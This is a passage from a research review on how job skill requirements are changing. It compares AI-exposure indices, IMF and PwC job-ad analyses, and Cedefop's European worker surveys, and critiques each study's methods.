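Neither analysis accounts for how unfamiliar the new skills are, which Tong and colleagues designed their skill distance to measure. No published study seems to have applied that distance, or a similar measure, to ads from after 2018, so it is unknown whether low-skilled occupations would still rank highest on it.

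Recent research from China does not fill the gap. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, analyzed 752.6 million Chinese job ads from January 2022 to June 2026. They used embeddings to recognize when different phrases mean the same thing, not to measure how much an occupation had changed. Their catalog groups 797 phrasings of "maintain client relationships" into one task, which would prevent many of the false changes that rewording causes in other studies.

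Chen and colleagues also separate what a candidate must have, such as a certificate, from what the person hired will do. From late 2023, Chinese employers asked for more credentials, but within occupations the balance between tasks that language models could do and other tasks stayed roughly the same. Employers can therefore ask more of applicants without a matching change in the work. Skill lists like Lightcast's mix requirements and tasks, so some of the change they record may be in hiring standards rather than in the job.

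Tong and colleagues trained their published embeddings on job ads from 2010 to 2018, so the embeddings don't include skills that employers have only started to request since then, such as prompt engineering. To repeat their calculation, a researcher would have to license recent ads and retrain the model before measuring how much any occupation's skill requirements had changed.

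## Generative AI and the exposure of high-paid work

Nobody seems to have measured skill distance in recent job ads, so claims about whom generative AI will affect most rely largely on estimates of AI exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. According to the best-known estimates from 2013, automation would reach low-paid jobs first. According to equally prominent estimates ten years later, well-paid office work was the most exposed.

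### From routine work to language work

Frey and Osborne used expert judgments on 70 occupations to estimate risk scores for 702. The scores fell steeply as pay and education rose, largely because of the variables they chose. Three of the nine O*NET variables behind the scores concern dexterity and awkward working positions. The other six are social or creative, such as persuasion, and jobs that need a lot of these usually pay well and require a degree.

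Later data on how people use AI undermine part of that assumption. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, found that people often use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for teaching and advising. They seldom use it for negotiating or for caring for others, so the assumption holds up better for those tasks.

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who published the most influential scores for language models in 2023, rated tasks instead of whole jobs. Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 went through about 19,000 O*NET tasks and judged whether a language model could halve the time each one takes without lowering the quality. They put a task in one class if the model could do this by itself, and in another if it would need further software built around it. An occupation's score is:

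Exposure = share of tasks exposed directly + δ × share of tasks that need further software

Eloundou and colleagues set δ, the weight on tasks that need further software, at one half. If two of a job's ten tasks are directly exposed and four need further software, the job scores 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A language model can't lay bricks or lift patients, so jobs made up of such tasks score close to zero, and most of the lowest-paid jobs are physical.

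Zhang and Schintler's *Navigating Workforce Transformation*, a draft paper from a 2025 conference, compares the two generations of scores by O*NET job zone. For language models, it uses an index by Edward Felten and colleagues that rates how much AI applications overlap with 52 human abilities and weights those abilities by their importance in each job.

| Job zone | Frey and Osborne's automation risk | Language-model exposure |
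|---|---|---|
| 1 (little or no preparation) | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 5 (extensive preparation) | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The two columns use different scales, so a 0.78 in one can't be compared directly with a 0.81 in the other. The risk score estimates the chance that machines could do the whole job, while the exposure index also covers tasks that AI would help a person do. For example, a lawyer's high exposure score may only mean that AI would help them draft contracts faster.

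### Exposure by pay and education in 2026

More recent estimates still show the most exposure in well-paid work. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven openly available AI models rate the O*NET tasks again, this time for a system that can browse the web and use office software. The models also read recent news and research on each task and had to identify its most time-consuming part. One version of the index averages the seven ratings, and another weights the models to match records of which tasks people use Claude for.

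| Average exposure | Lowest-paid fifth of US workers | Highest-paid fifth | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings | 0.177 | 0.498 | 2.8 |
| 2026 ratings, simple average | 0.127 | 0.493 | 3.9 |
| 2026 ratings, matched to Claude use | 0.086 | 0.418 | 4.9 |

The ratio grew mainly because the scores of low-paid jobs fell. The difference between the top and bottom fifths was 0.32 in the 2023 ratings and 0.33 in the version matched to Claude use. Matching also pulls the scores towards the jobs that Claude's users have, many of which are analytical and well paid, so the simple average is the better guide to the pay pattern.

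The number of exposed workers is much less certain than the pattern. In the 2023 ratings, 36.2 million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. That figure drops to 5.5 million if δ is 0, so that only direct exposure counts, and rises to 74.1 million if δ is 1. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle the right value of δ, because it depends on how much weight to give software that nobody has built yet.

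Steele and Cruz compared seven sets of scores and found that exposure rises with pay and occupational complexity in those published since 2020. Two older sets, Frey and Osborne's scores and the suitability scores that Steffen used, do not fit this pattern. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates jobs by how feasible it is to train AI on their tasks through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices a task and learns from scored attempts. Exposure was higher at the top of the pay scale than at the bottom, but highest in between. By career level, it was 37.0 for entry-level positions, 42.9 for mid-level ones and 34.2 for executives.

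There is less evidence that uses required education directly. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) measures adoption through the instructions for AI agents that people share on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Adoption was highest in the best-paid and most-educated occupations. GitHub's users are mostly programmers, so this measure probably misses much of the AI use in other jobs.

Exposure therefore still follows the same pattern whether skill is measured by pay or education, as it did in 2013, but it is now greatest at the top. The two measures can give different results for particular jobs. Elevator installers are well paid but do mostly physical work, so education predicts their exposure better than pay does. Neither measure predicts exposure well in healthcare, where Steele and Cruz found the best combination of high pay and low exposure. In Mouchel and colleagues' matched index,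 general pediatricians score 0.05, down from 0.48 in the 2023 ratings, because they spend most of their time seeing patients. Clerical jobs, by contrast, are highly exposed but seldom pay well or require a degree.

A low score also means only that language models and similar software can do little of the work. *Changing landscape of skills in the age of AI* (Bardak, 2026), a review by the European Training Foundation with other EU and UN agencies, describes highly educated white-collar workers as particularly exposed to AI. But it reports that robots are reducing the importance of manual skills in routine work, such as moving uniform packages along fixed routes. Warehouse workers may have to adapt to those machines even though they score low on language-model exposure.

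### New skills in the IMF's study of job ads

Exposure scores are predictions, so testing them requires data on what employers have asked for since. *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) staff study, used Lightcast job ads from Brazil, Denmark, Germany, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. It counted a skill as new if less than 1% of the US ads that listed it between 2010 and 2024 dated from 2010 or 2011, after adjusting for the growing number of ads.

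About one in ten job ads in the advanced economies listed a new skill, compared with about one in twenty in the two emerging economies. Most new skills were in information technology, and ads for managers, professionals and technicians listed new skills most often. In the United States, two of the ten skills most often requested of data analysts were new (Power BI and Tableau, both programs for displaying data), while none of the top ten for cashiers were new.

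Like Deming and Noray's count of new skills, this definition leaves out established skills that spread to other occupations, such as database administration among batchmakers. The study is therefore weak evidence against Tong and colleagues' finding, which is about skills unfamiliar to the worker.

Job ads that ask for new skills offer higher pay. Jaumotte and colleagues compared US and British ads from 2020 to 2024 that matched on occupation, industry, county, year and number of skills. Ads that asked for a new skill offered 3% to 3.4% more. With four or more new skills, the premium was 8.5% in the United States and 15.1% in the United Kingdom. Low-skill occupations in the United Kingdom were the only group without a gain. The study compared similar employers, not ads from the same employer, so part of the premium may reflect better-paying employers adopting new tools earlier.

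### Gains at the top and bottom

Jaumotte and colleagues also estimated how new skills affected local labour markets between 2013 and 2023. They scored each US commuting zone based on its residents' occupations in 2000 and how quickly demand for new skills had grown in those occupations nationwide. A local boom might itself raise demand for new skills, so they used early demand in California and the United Kingdom to isolate the growth that came from outside the area.

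A one-percentage-point rise in the share of job ads with new skills raised average pay by 2.3% and employment by 1.3%. The share actually rose by 3.3 points over the period, which implies gains of about 7.6% in pay and 4.3% in employment. In Germany, where the data cover only 2019 to 2023, a one-point rise increased pay by 0.9% and had no significant effect on employment.

In the United States, high-skill occupations gained the most, and low-skill ones also gained. The effects on the middle group, white-collar and blue-collar occupations, were smaller and not statistically significant. In *New Skills and AI Are Reshaping the Future of Work*, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, describes middle-skill jobs as being squeezed (Georgieva, 2026). However, the local estimates show no clear gain or loss for middle-skill workers.

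Jaumotte and colleagues think low-skilled workers gained because better-paid people nearby spent more on services. A waiter can earn more because software engineers eat out more often, without having to learn anything new. The gain therefore helps low-paid workers but is not evidence that their jobs changed.

The study also defines skill level differently from the others, sorting occupations into four broad types under a scheme by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. The low-skill group consists mainly of service jobs. Food batchmakers and truck drivers would presumably count as blue-collar and so fall in the middle, although batchmakers are low-skilled by skill count. A reader who combined the IMF's results with Tong and colleagues' could easily and wrongly assume that the gains of waiters and cleaners also apply to batchmakers.

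### Employment where employers want AI skills

New AI skills appeared in fewer than 1% of US job ads before 2015 and almost 5% by 2025. Demand for them did not raise overall employment in the areas where it grew, although demand for other new skills did.

Jaumotte and colleagues then classified occupations by exposure to AI and by complementarity, which is how far AI is likely to help workers instead of replacing them. About 30% of workers are in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity. Five years after AI skills appeared in local ads, employment in these occupations was 6.3% lower for each additional percentage point of demand for AI skills. Demand had risen by 0.57 points, which gives the study's headline figure of 3.6% lower employment.

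Regions with five years of data after AI skills appeared must have had employers asking for those skills by about 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The 3.6% figure therefore describes places that took up an earlier generation of AI, and the effect of generative AI could be larger or smaller. Employment in low-exposure occupations was also 4% to 5% lower in the first and third years. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest that job losses in exposed occupations may have spilled over to these occupations, but something else about those regions could have reduced employment in both groups.

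### PwC's comparison of exposed and less exposed jobs

The *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), by the accounting and consulting firm PwC, provides the most direct comparison of exposure with skill change. It draws on more than a billion job ads from 27 countries and territories, including 449 million from the United States. Most of the ads come from Lightcast. PwC measured skill change with Deming and Noray's method, which adds up the changes in each skill's share of ads. To measure exposure, it updated Felten and colleagues' index by having its own data and AI specialists rate how far current AI overlaps with each human ability. It divided occupations into four groups by exposure.

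Between 2019 and 2025, skills changed 2.2 times as much in the most exposed quarter of occupations as in the least exposed. The gap has widened quickly.

| Period | How much more skills changed in the most exposed quarter |
|---|---|
| 2019–2023 | 25% |
| 2019–2024 | 66% |
| 2019–2025 | 116% |

The total for the most exposed jobs must have grown by at least 73% in two years, unless the total for the least exposed jobs fell after 2023. The timing of this growth fits the spread of generative AI. The growth is also the clearest sign so far that requirements are now changing fastest in the most exposed jobs, which tend to be better paid.

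The measure tends to give these jobs higher scores, however, because office jobs usually have longer skill lists. A constant difference in length could not explain a widening gap, but ads for exposed jobs also seem to have become longer. In one group of exposed jobs, PwC reports that the number of ads rose by 39% between 2018 and 2025 and the number of skills requested rose by 68%, which works out to about 21% more skills per ad. The same calculation gives 14% for another group. Deming and Noray adjusted for longer ads, but PwC's worked example does not. If PwC's full analysis also made no adjustment, some of the measured change only reflects longer lists.

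Other causes affect the same jobs. Steele and Cruz cite research that found a correlation of 0.7 between the jobs people can do remotely and those generative AI can do. Employers who moved office work online during the pandemic would have changed their ads for many of the most exposed occupations. The move to remote work explains the gap that existed by 2023 better than its growth afterwards.

PwC also advises companies on adopting AI, which is a reason to check its stronger claims. It claims that the most exposed entry-level jobs in the United States are seven times as likely as the least exposed to demand skills that employers used to expect only of senior staff. Among the skills that first appeared in entry-level ads between 2019 and 2025, 52% were traditionally senior ones in the most exposed quarter of jobs, compared with 7% in the least exposed. PwC also claims that ads for the "seniorised"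 entry-level jobs grew by 35%, while ads for other exposed entry-level jobs fell by 10%.

The thresholds alone could produce some of that growth result. PwC counts a skill as new to an occupation if it had five or fewer mentions in 2019 and more than ten in 2025. Suppose one ad in a thousand mentions leadership in both years, and the occupation grows from 5,000 ads to 11,000. Mentions rise from 5 to 11, so leadership counts as a new skill, although employers are no more likely to ask for it. Growing occupations are therefore more likely to qualify as seniorised, which makes seniorised jobs appear to grow faster.

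A large change in exposed jobs could also lower the skill they require. PwC classifies 52% of advertised jobs as ones where AI takes over the more expert tasks and 22% as ones where it takes over the simpler tasks. Between 2021 and 2025, advertised pay rose by 26% in the first group and by 37% in the second. PwC puts accounting clerks in the first group, although Autor and Thompson used them as their example of a job that computers had made more expert. The classification is a prediction based on which tasks AI could do, so it does not show that accounting clerks' work has already become simpler.

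### Exposure as a predictor of moving up

Zhang and Schintler asked whether the older automation-risk index or an index of language-model exposure better predicts upskilling. They defined upskilling differently, as a worker's move to an occupation in a higher O*NET job zone. They used US Current Population Survey data on about 34,000 job changes between 2009 and 2023, and sorted the occupations workers left into four groups by whether those occupations scored high or low on each index.

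Among workers with similar characteristics, such as age and education, those in occupations with high language-model exposure and low automation risk, such as management analysis, were the most likely to move up. Those in occupations with low exposure and high automation risk, such as pressing clothes, were the least likely. Zhang and Schintler conclude that language models tend to complement skilled workers, while older automation displaces less skilled ones.

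The raw correlations in the same paper have the opposite signs. Upward moves were more common from occupations with higher automation risk (0.29) and less common from those with higher language-model exposure (−0.22). Jobs with higher automation risk are mostly in the lower job zones, which would explain this, since workers in zone 1 can only move up and those in zone 5 can only move down. The model's listed controls do not include the starting zone. The model also includes both the two indices and the four groups built from them, so the group estimates show only the differences that remain after accounting for the indices.

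The paper also wrongly reports that workers in the worst-placed group were 12% less likely to move up, because it treats a coefficient of −0.884 as a ratio. In this kind of model, that coefficient means the odds were about 59% lower. The direction of the result is also doubtful because it conflicts with the raw correlations. The data end in 2023, only a year after ChatGPT's release, so they mostly show how people moved between jobs before language models could have affected those moves.

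### Whether the 2010 to 2018 pattern can last

Tong and colleagues' data cover 2010 to 2018, ending four years before the release of ChatGPT. In those years, the unfamiliar skills that reached low-skilled jobs were largely ordinary digital ones that office workers already had. Pay explained only about 2% of the variation in skill change, so a modest increase in unfamiliar requirements at the top of the pay scale would remove or reverse the pattern. The results therefore can't show who faces more change now, when generative AI overlaps with a different set of jobs.

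Low-paid jobs will keep changing more only if two conditions hold. Employers must keep introducing unfamiliar tools to those jobs, such as warehouse robots, scheduling software or AI assistants for care workers, and the new requirements in well-paid jobs must stay close to what people there already know. The second condition is plausible for programmers, for whom an AI coding tool may be just another piece of software. It is less obvious for lawyers or market researchers, whose training included nothing similar. In Jaumotte and colleagues' data on US workers' profiles, people with degrees in computing, science and engineering accounted for nearly 60% of the skills for developing AI, but skills for using it were spread across many more fields.

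Employers would also have to mention the change in their ads. Around 95% of US ads listed no AI skill in 2025, though many of the people hired through them probably use AI at work. If employers come to assume that applicants can use AI, as most now assume they can use email, ads will understate how much well-paid jobs have changed. Bardak adds that the effect on skills depends on how employers introduce AI and organize the work around it. Two law firms with the same software could therefore ask for quite different skills.

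Repeating Tong and colleagues' calculation on current ads might not settle the matter, because their measure makes it hard for jobs with long skill lists to score high. Suppose that any two different skills have a similarity of 0.3. An occupation with 5 core skills scores 0.064 if one of them is replaced, while an occupation with 40 scores only 0.055 even if all 40 are replaced. Generative AI could transform a programmer's job completely and the batchmaker's would still appear to have changed more, unless the programmer's new skills were much less similar to the old ones than this example assumes.

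## Worker surveys in Europe: low-qualified workers and low-skill jobs

Worker surveys ask people about the jobs they already hold, so their results, unlike those from job ads, don't depend on how many skills an employer lists. The largest surveys of this kind in Europe come from Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training. Their results mostly match Deming and Noray's finding that high-skilled work changes more. But when low-qualified workers do get new technology, it disrupts their tasks at least as much as anyone else's.

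### Low-qualified workers and low-skill jobs

A "low-skilled worker" can be a person with little schooling or a person whose job requires little skill. Cedefop's *Skill development and employment pathways for adults with low skill levels* (2026) separates the two. Low-qualified workers did not complete upper secondary education, which usually ends at about 18. Low-skill jobs are those whose holders report limited demands for literacy and numeracy, dealing with people, and solving problems or developing ideas. The first definition is based on the worker's own schooling, not the education that employers ask for in job ads.

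About 16% of workers in the EU were low-qualified in 2024, according to the official labour force survey. The share was 20% in Cedefop's 2021 survey, which also covered Norway and Iceland. Low-skill jobs made up 50% of employment in that survey.

Low-qualified workers and workers in low-skill jobs are only partly the same people. Among low-qualified workers, 64% have low-skill jobs, but so do 59% of those who finished upper secondary school and 36% of those with a degree or similar qualification. Low-qualified workers therefore hold only about a quarter of low-skill jobs. The summary of the Cedefop paper gives their share as over two thirds, which would be possible only if a third of all workers were low-qualified. That figure seems to come from misreading the 64% as the share of low-skill jobs held by low-qualified workers.

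The low-skill category is broad enough to include 39% of information technology professionals and 34% of health professionals. Cedefop suggests that this is because computers have made some demanding occupations more routine, but a high cutoff would also put many professionals in the category. Cedefop cites a much lower earlier estimate, that about one in four workers rarely do basic calculations or read anything beyond simple texts at work. The 50% is therefore better understood as the less demanding half of jobs than as a distinct group of very simple ones.

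### Who appears to be at risk

Which occupations look vulnerable depends on the definition of low skill. The table gives each group's share of low-qualified workers and of low-skill jobs in the 2021 survey.

| Occupation group | Low-qualified workers | Low-skill jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | 6% | 25% |
| Professionals | 5% | 35% |
| Clerical workers | 14% | 55% |
| Service and sales workers | 31% | 53% |
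| Craft workers | 28% | 64% |
| Machine operators, drivers and assemblers | 38% | 77% |
| Elementary occupations, such as cleaning | 50% | 70% |

If low skill means low qualifications, elementary occupations look most vulnerable and clerical workers look fairly safe. If it means low job requirements, machine operators and drivers look most vulnerable, and more than half of clerical jobs are low-skill. The ranking of countries also depends on the definition. Low-qualified people make up more than a quarter of the active population in Portugal and 5% or less in Czechia, but 61% of Czech jobs are low-skill, the highest share in the survey, compared with 46% of Portuguese jobs.

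Cedefop forecasts that the number of jobs held by low-qualified workers will fall by 32% between 2025 and 2035. Only 2% of job openings between 2021 and 2035 will be for people with low qualifications, and more than half will require high ones. Even in elementary occupations, most openings will require at least upper secondary education.

These figures do not mean that a third of low-skill jobs will disappear. Low-qualified workers are becoming scarcer as older generations retire. In 2024 they made up 21% of workers aged 60 or over but 11% of those aged 25 to 39. If a cleaner who left school at 15 retires and a cleaner with an upper secondary certificate takes over, the number of jobs held by low-qualified workers falls by one, although the job is the same. Employment in the least skilled group of occupations was almost the same in 2023 as in 2013, but 3% lower than in 2019.

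Cedefop also lists ten occupation groups that combine a poor employment outlook, shrinking opportunities for low-qualified workers and many low-skill jobs. These groups, which include drivers, office clerks, skilled farm workers and cleaners, account for almost 44 million workers. More than 10 million of them are low-qualified, and more than 30 million have low-skill jobs. A training program for people without upper secondary education would therefore miss most of those in low-skill jobs.

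### Technological change that displaces skills

Cedefop ran its first European skills and jobs survey in 2014, covering about 49,000 employees in the 28 countries then in the EU. Employees reported whether the technologies they used at work had changed in the previous five years, or since they started the job if that was more recent. They also rated, from 0 to 10, how likely it was that several of their skills would become outdated in the next five years.

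*Skills-Displacing Technological Change and Its Impact on Jobs* (McGuinness, Pouliakas and Redmond, 2019) combined the two answers, counting a worker as experiencing skills-displacing technological change if the technology had changed and the worker gave a rating of 7 or higher. About 43% of employees reported new technology, and 24% gave a rating that high. Only 16% met both conditions, ranging from under 7% in Bulgaria to 28% in Estonia.

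The measure records what workers expect, and the question about outdated skills does not mention technology, so a worker with new software could be expecting an unrelated skill to lose its value. Still, McGuinness and colleagues found that workers with new technology were more likely to expect their skills to become outdated, even after adjusting for personal and job characteristics. People in fast-changing fields may also be more aware that skills can become outdated than people in jobs that have changed little so far.

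The most affected workers included IT staff, some managers, engineers, teachers and health professionals, while the least affected included cleaners, food preparation assistants, care workers, labourers and drivers. In a comparison with workers who met neither condition, professionals were 17 percentage points more likely to be affected than workers in elementary occupations, and associate professionals, such as technicians, were 21 points more likely. Workers with higher education were 7 points more likely to be affected than low-qualified workers. These estimates adjust for other characteristics, such as age and firm size.

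Most affected workers described their jobs as improving. About 90% said their skills had improved since they started the job, compared with 82% of other employees. Affected workers were 7 to 9 percentage points more likely than unaffected workers to say that their tasks had become more varied, and 11 points more likely to have had training. Their jobs also scored about 3 points higher on an 80-point scale of skill demands.

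They earned about 2% more, but the difference was not statistically significant when McGuinness and colleagues matched them with similar unaffected workers. They were also about 20 percentage points more likely to fear losing their job within a year. The 3% who said their skills had worsened had less varied tasks and much lower job satisfaction, but their pay did not differ significantly from that of unaffected workers.

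McGuinness and colleagues are right to avoid strong claims about cause. Employers may give new technology to their most capable staff, who would have had more varied work and more training anyway. The survey also covers only people with jobs, so it excludes anyone out of work because technology made their skills worthless. This omission probably affects the results most for routine jobs.

### New technology in 2020 and 2021

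The second survey, described in Cedefop's *Setting Europe on course for a human digital transition* (2022), covered more than 46,000 workers in 29 countries in 2021. It asked whether people had new digital or computerized technology in their main job, and whether they had gained or lost tasks as a result. McGuinness, Redmond and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Change and the Upskilling of European Workers*, found that 57% had no new technology and 15% had new technology but the same tasks. Another 5% had only lost tasks, 10% had only gained them, and 13% had both gained and lost tasks.

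Better-educated workers were much more likely to have new technology. The table shows percentages calculated from the paper's worker counts, without adjusting for differences between countries or jobs.

| Worker's education | Had new technology | Tasks changed, among those with new technology | Both lost and gained tasks, among those with new technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 28% | 71% | 39% |
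| Medium | 34% | 67% | 32% |
| High | 50% | 65% | 30% |

The first column is consistent with the job-ad studies that count changes, such as Deming and Noray's and Lightcast's. The other two seem closer to Tong and colleagues' finding that low-skilled occupations acquire fewer new skills, but less familiar ones. Low-qualified workers got new technology less often, but when they did, it was more likely to change their daily work. The survey did not measure how unfamiliar the new tasks were, so this is only indirect support for Tong and colleagues. The low-qualified workers with new technology may also have been concentrated in particular countries or industries.

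The pandemic probably widened the gap in the first column, because it moved office work online while cleaners and drivers kept working in person. The survey also predates generative AI. Cedefop has been preparing a third survey, on digital and AI technologies (*3rd European skills and jobs survey*, 2025 call for tenders).

### Why workers in low-skill jobs report little new learning

In the 2021 survey, 68% of workers in low-skill jobs saw no need to develop their skills, and only 8% felt a strong need to improve their digital skills. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that low-skilled occupations face the most pressure to re-skill, though there are several possible explanations.

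The simplest explanation is that most of these jobs did not change. More than 70% of low-qualified workers had no new technology at work in 2020 and 2021, and among workers in low-skill jobs, machine operators and drivers used digital tools least. Lightcast's low scores for cooks and dishwashers fit this explanation. But the survey questions were about digital and computerized technology, so the answers would not show changes such as new hygiene rules or a switch from stacking shelves to serving customers.

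Workers in low-skill jobs may also report little learning because employers give them little training. About a quarter of them had taken a course in the previous year, compared with 53% of other workers, and 28% had received on-the-job training, compared with 51%. However, training mostly follows new technology. McGuinness and colleagues found that 51% of workers without new technology had received training, compared with 88% of those who had both lost and gained tasks.

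Among workers with similar technology and other job characteristics, those with higher education were only about 4 percentage points more likely to have had training than low-qualified ones. Workers with new technology were 14 to 26 points more likely to have had training than those without it. Low-qualified workers therefore seem to get less training mainly because they get less new technology. But employers could also be keeping new equipment away from staff they don't intend to train.

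Workers who lack training or varied work may not recognise that they need to learn. Cedefop found that people in low-skill jobs were more likely to see a need for new skills if their work involved varied assignments or learning new things. A Cedefop briefing note excerpted in Job Market Monitor's *Adult Learning in Europe* (2022) found that adults with little education or in elementary occupations were among the most likely to say they lacked skills their job required. They were also among the least likely to take part in adult learning. The 68% may therefore understate how many workers would benefit from training.

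In Cedefop's 2024 survey on AI, which covered 5,342 employees at all skill levels in 11 EU countries, 61% expected to need new skills. But 44% thought their employer was unlikely to provide training, according to Job Market Monitor's *AI in Europe* (2025).

Another possibility is that changes in requirements reach only new hires, in which case a survey would pick them up only as new people replaced existing staff. Workers in the 2021 survey had been in their jobs for ten years on average. Longer-serving workers were slightly less likely to have new technology, but ten extra years of service lowered the chance of both losing and gaining tasks by only about 2.5 percentage points. This estimate covers all skill levels, so comparing recent hires with long-serving staff in low-skill jobs alone would be a better test.

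New hires may also have the skills already. Among workers who considered themselves overqualified, 62% were in low-skill jobs. If an employer starts asking warehouse workers to use spreadsheets, Tong and colleagues' measure would record a change in the occupation, but a graduate in that job probably wouldn't need to learn how.

### How closely ads match the work

Employers may also ask for skills that the job hardly uses. Daly, Groes and Jensen (2025) tested this in Denmark in *Skill demand versus skill use* by comparing the skills requested in job ads with the tasks new employees said they did. They used official employment records to link 2,750 recent hires to ads their employer had placed for the same occupation shortly before they started. The hires had answered an open question about their main tasks in the Danish labour force survey between 2007 and 2017. The researchers sorted the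 words in the ads and answers into nine types of skill, such as cognitive, financial and customer service skills.

The ads asked for an average of six of the nine types of skill, but most workers who mentioned any of them mentioned only one. Cognitive skills appeared in 61% of the ads but only 6% of the workers' answers. Ads therefore seem to list everything a job might involve, while workers describe what they mainly do. Among workers whose ads asked for management skills, those who mainly used them earned more than the rest, but the reverse was true for customer service skills.

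About a tenth of workers mainly used a type of skill that their job ad had not mentioned. They did not leave sooner or earn less, so Daly and colleagues conclude that ads are generally a valid guide to the skills people use. But the test is fairly easy to pass. The ads list so many types of skill that one picked at random from the sample would have omitted a worker's main type only about a fifth of the time. When several ads matched one worker, Daly and colleagues counted a skill if any of the ads mentioned it, which made omissions less likely.

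The study covers professionals, technicians, clerical workers, and service and sales workers in private firms, but not manual jobs. It therefore gives stronger support for using job ads to study office work, where Deming and Noray found much of the change, than to study factory, farm and construction work, where Tong and colleagues found some of the largest changes. Its skill categories are also far broader than the 15,000 skills in the US data. Daly and colleagues could check whether workers in jobs advertised as requiring computer skills use them, but not whether people who mix ingredients in a food factory use databases.
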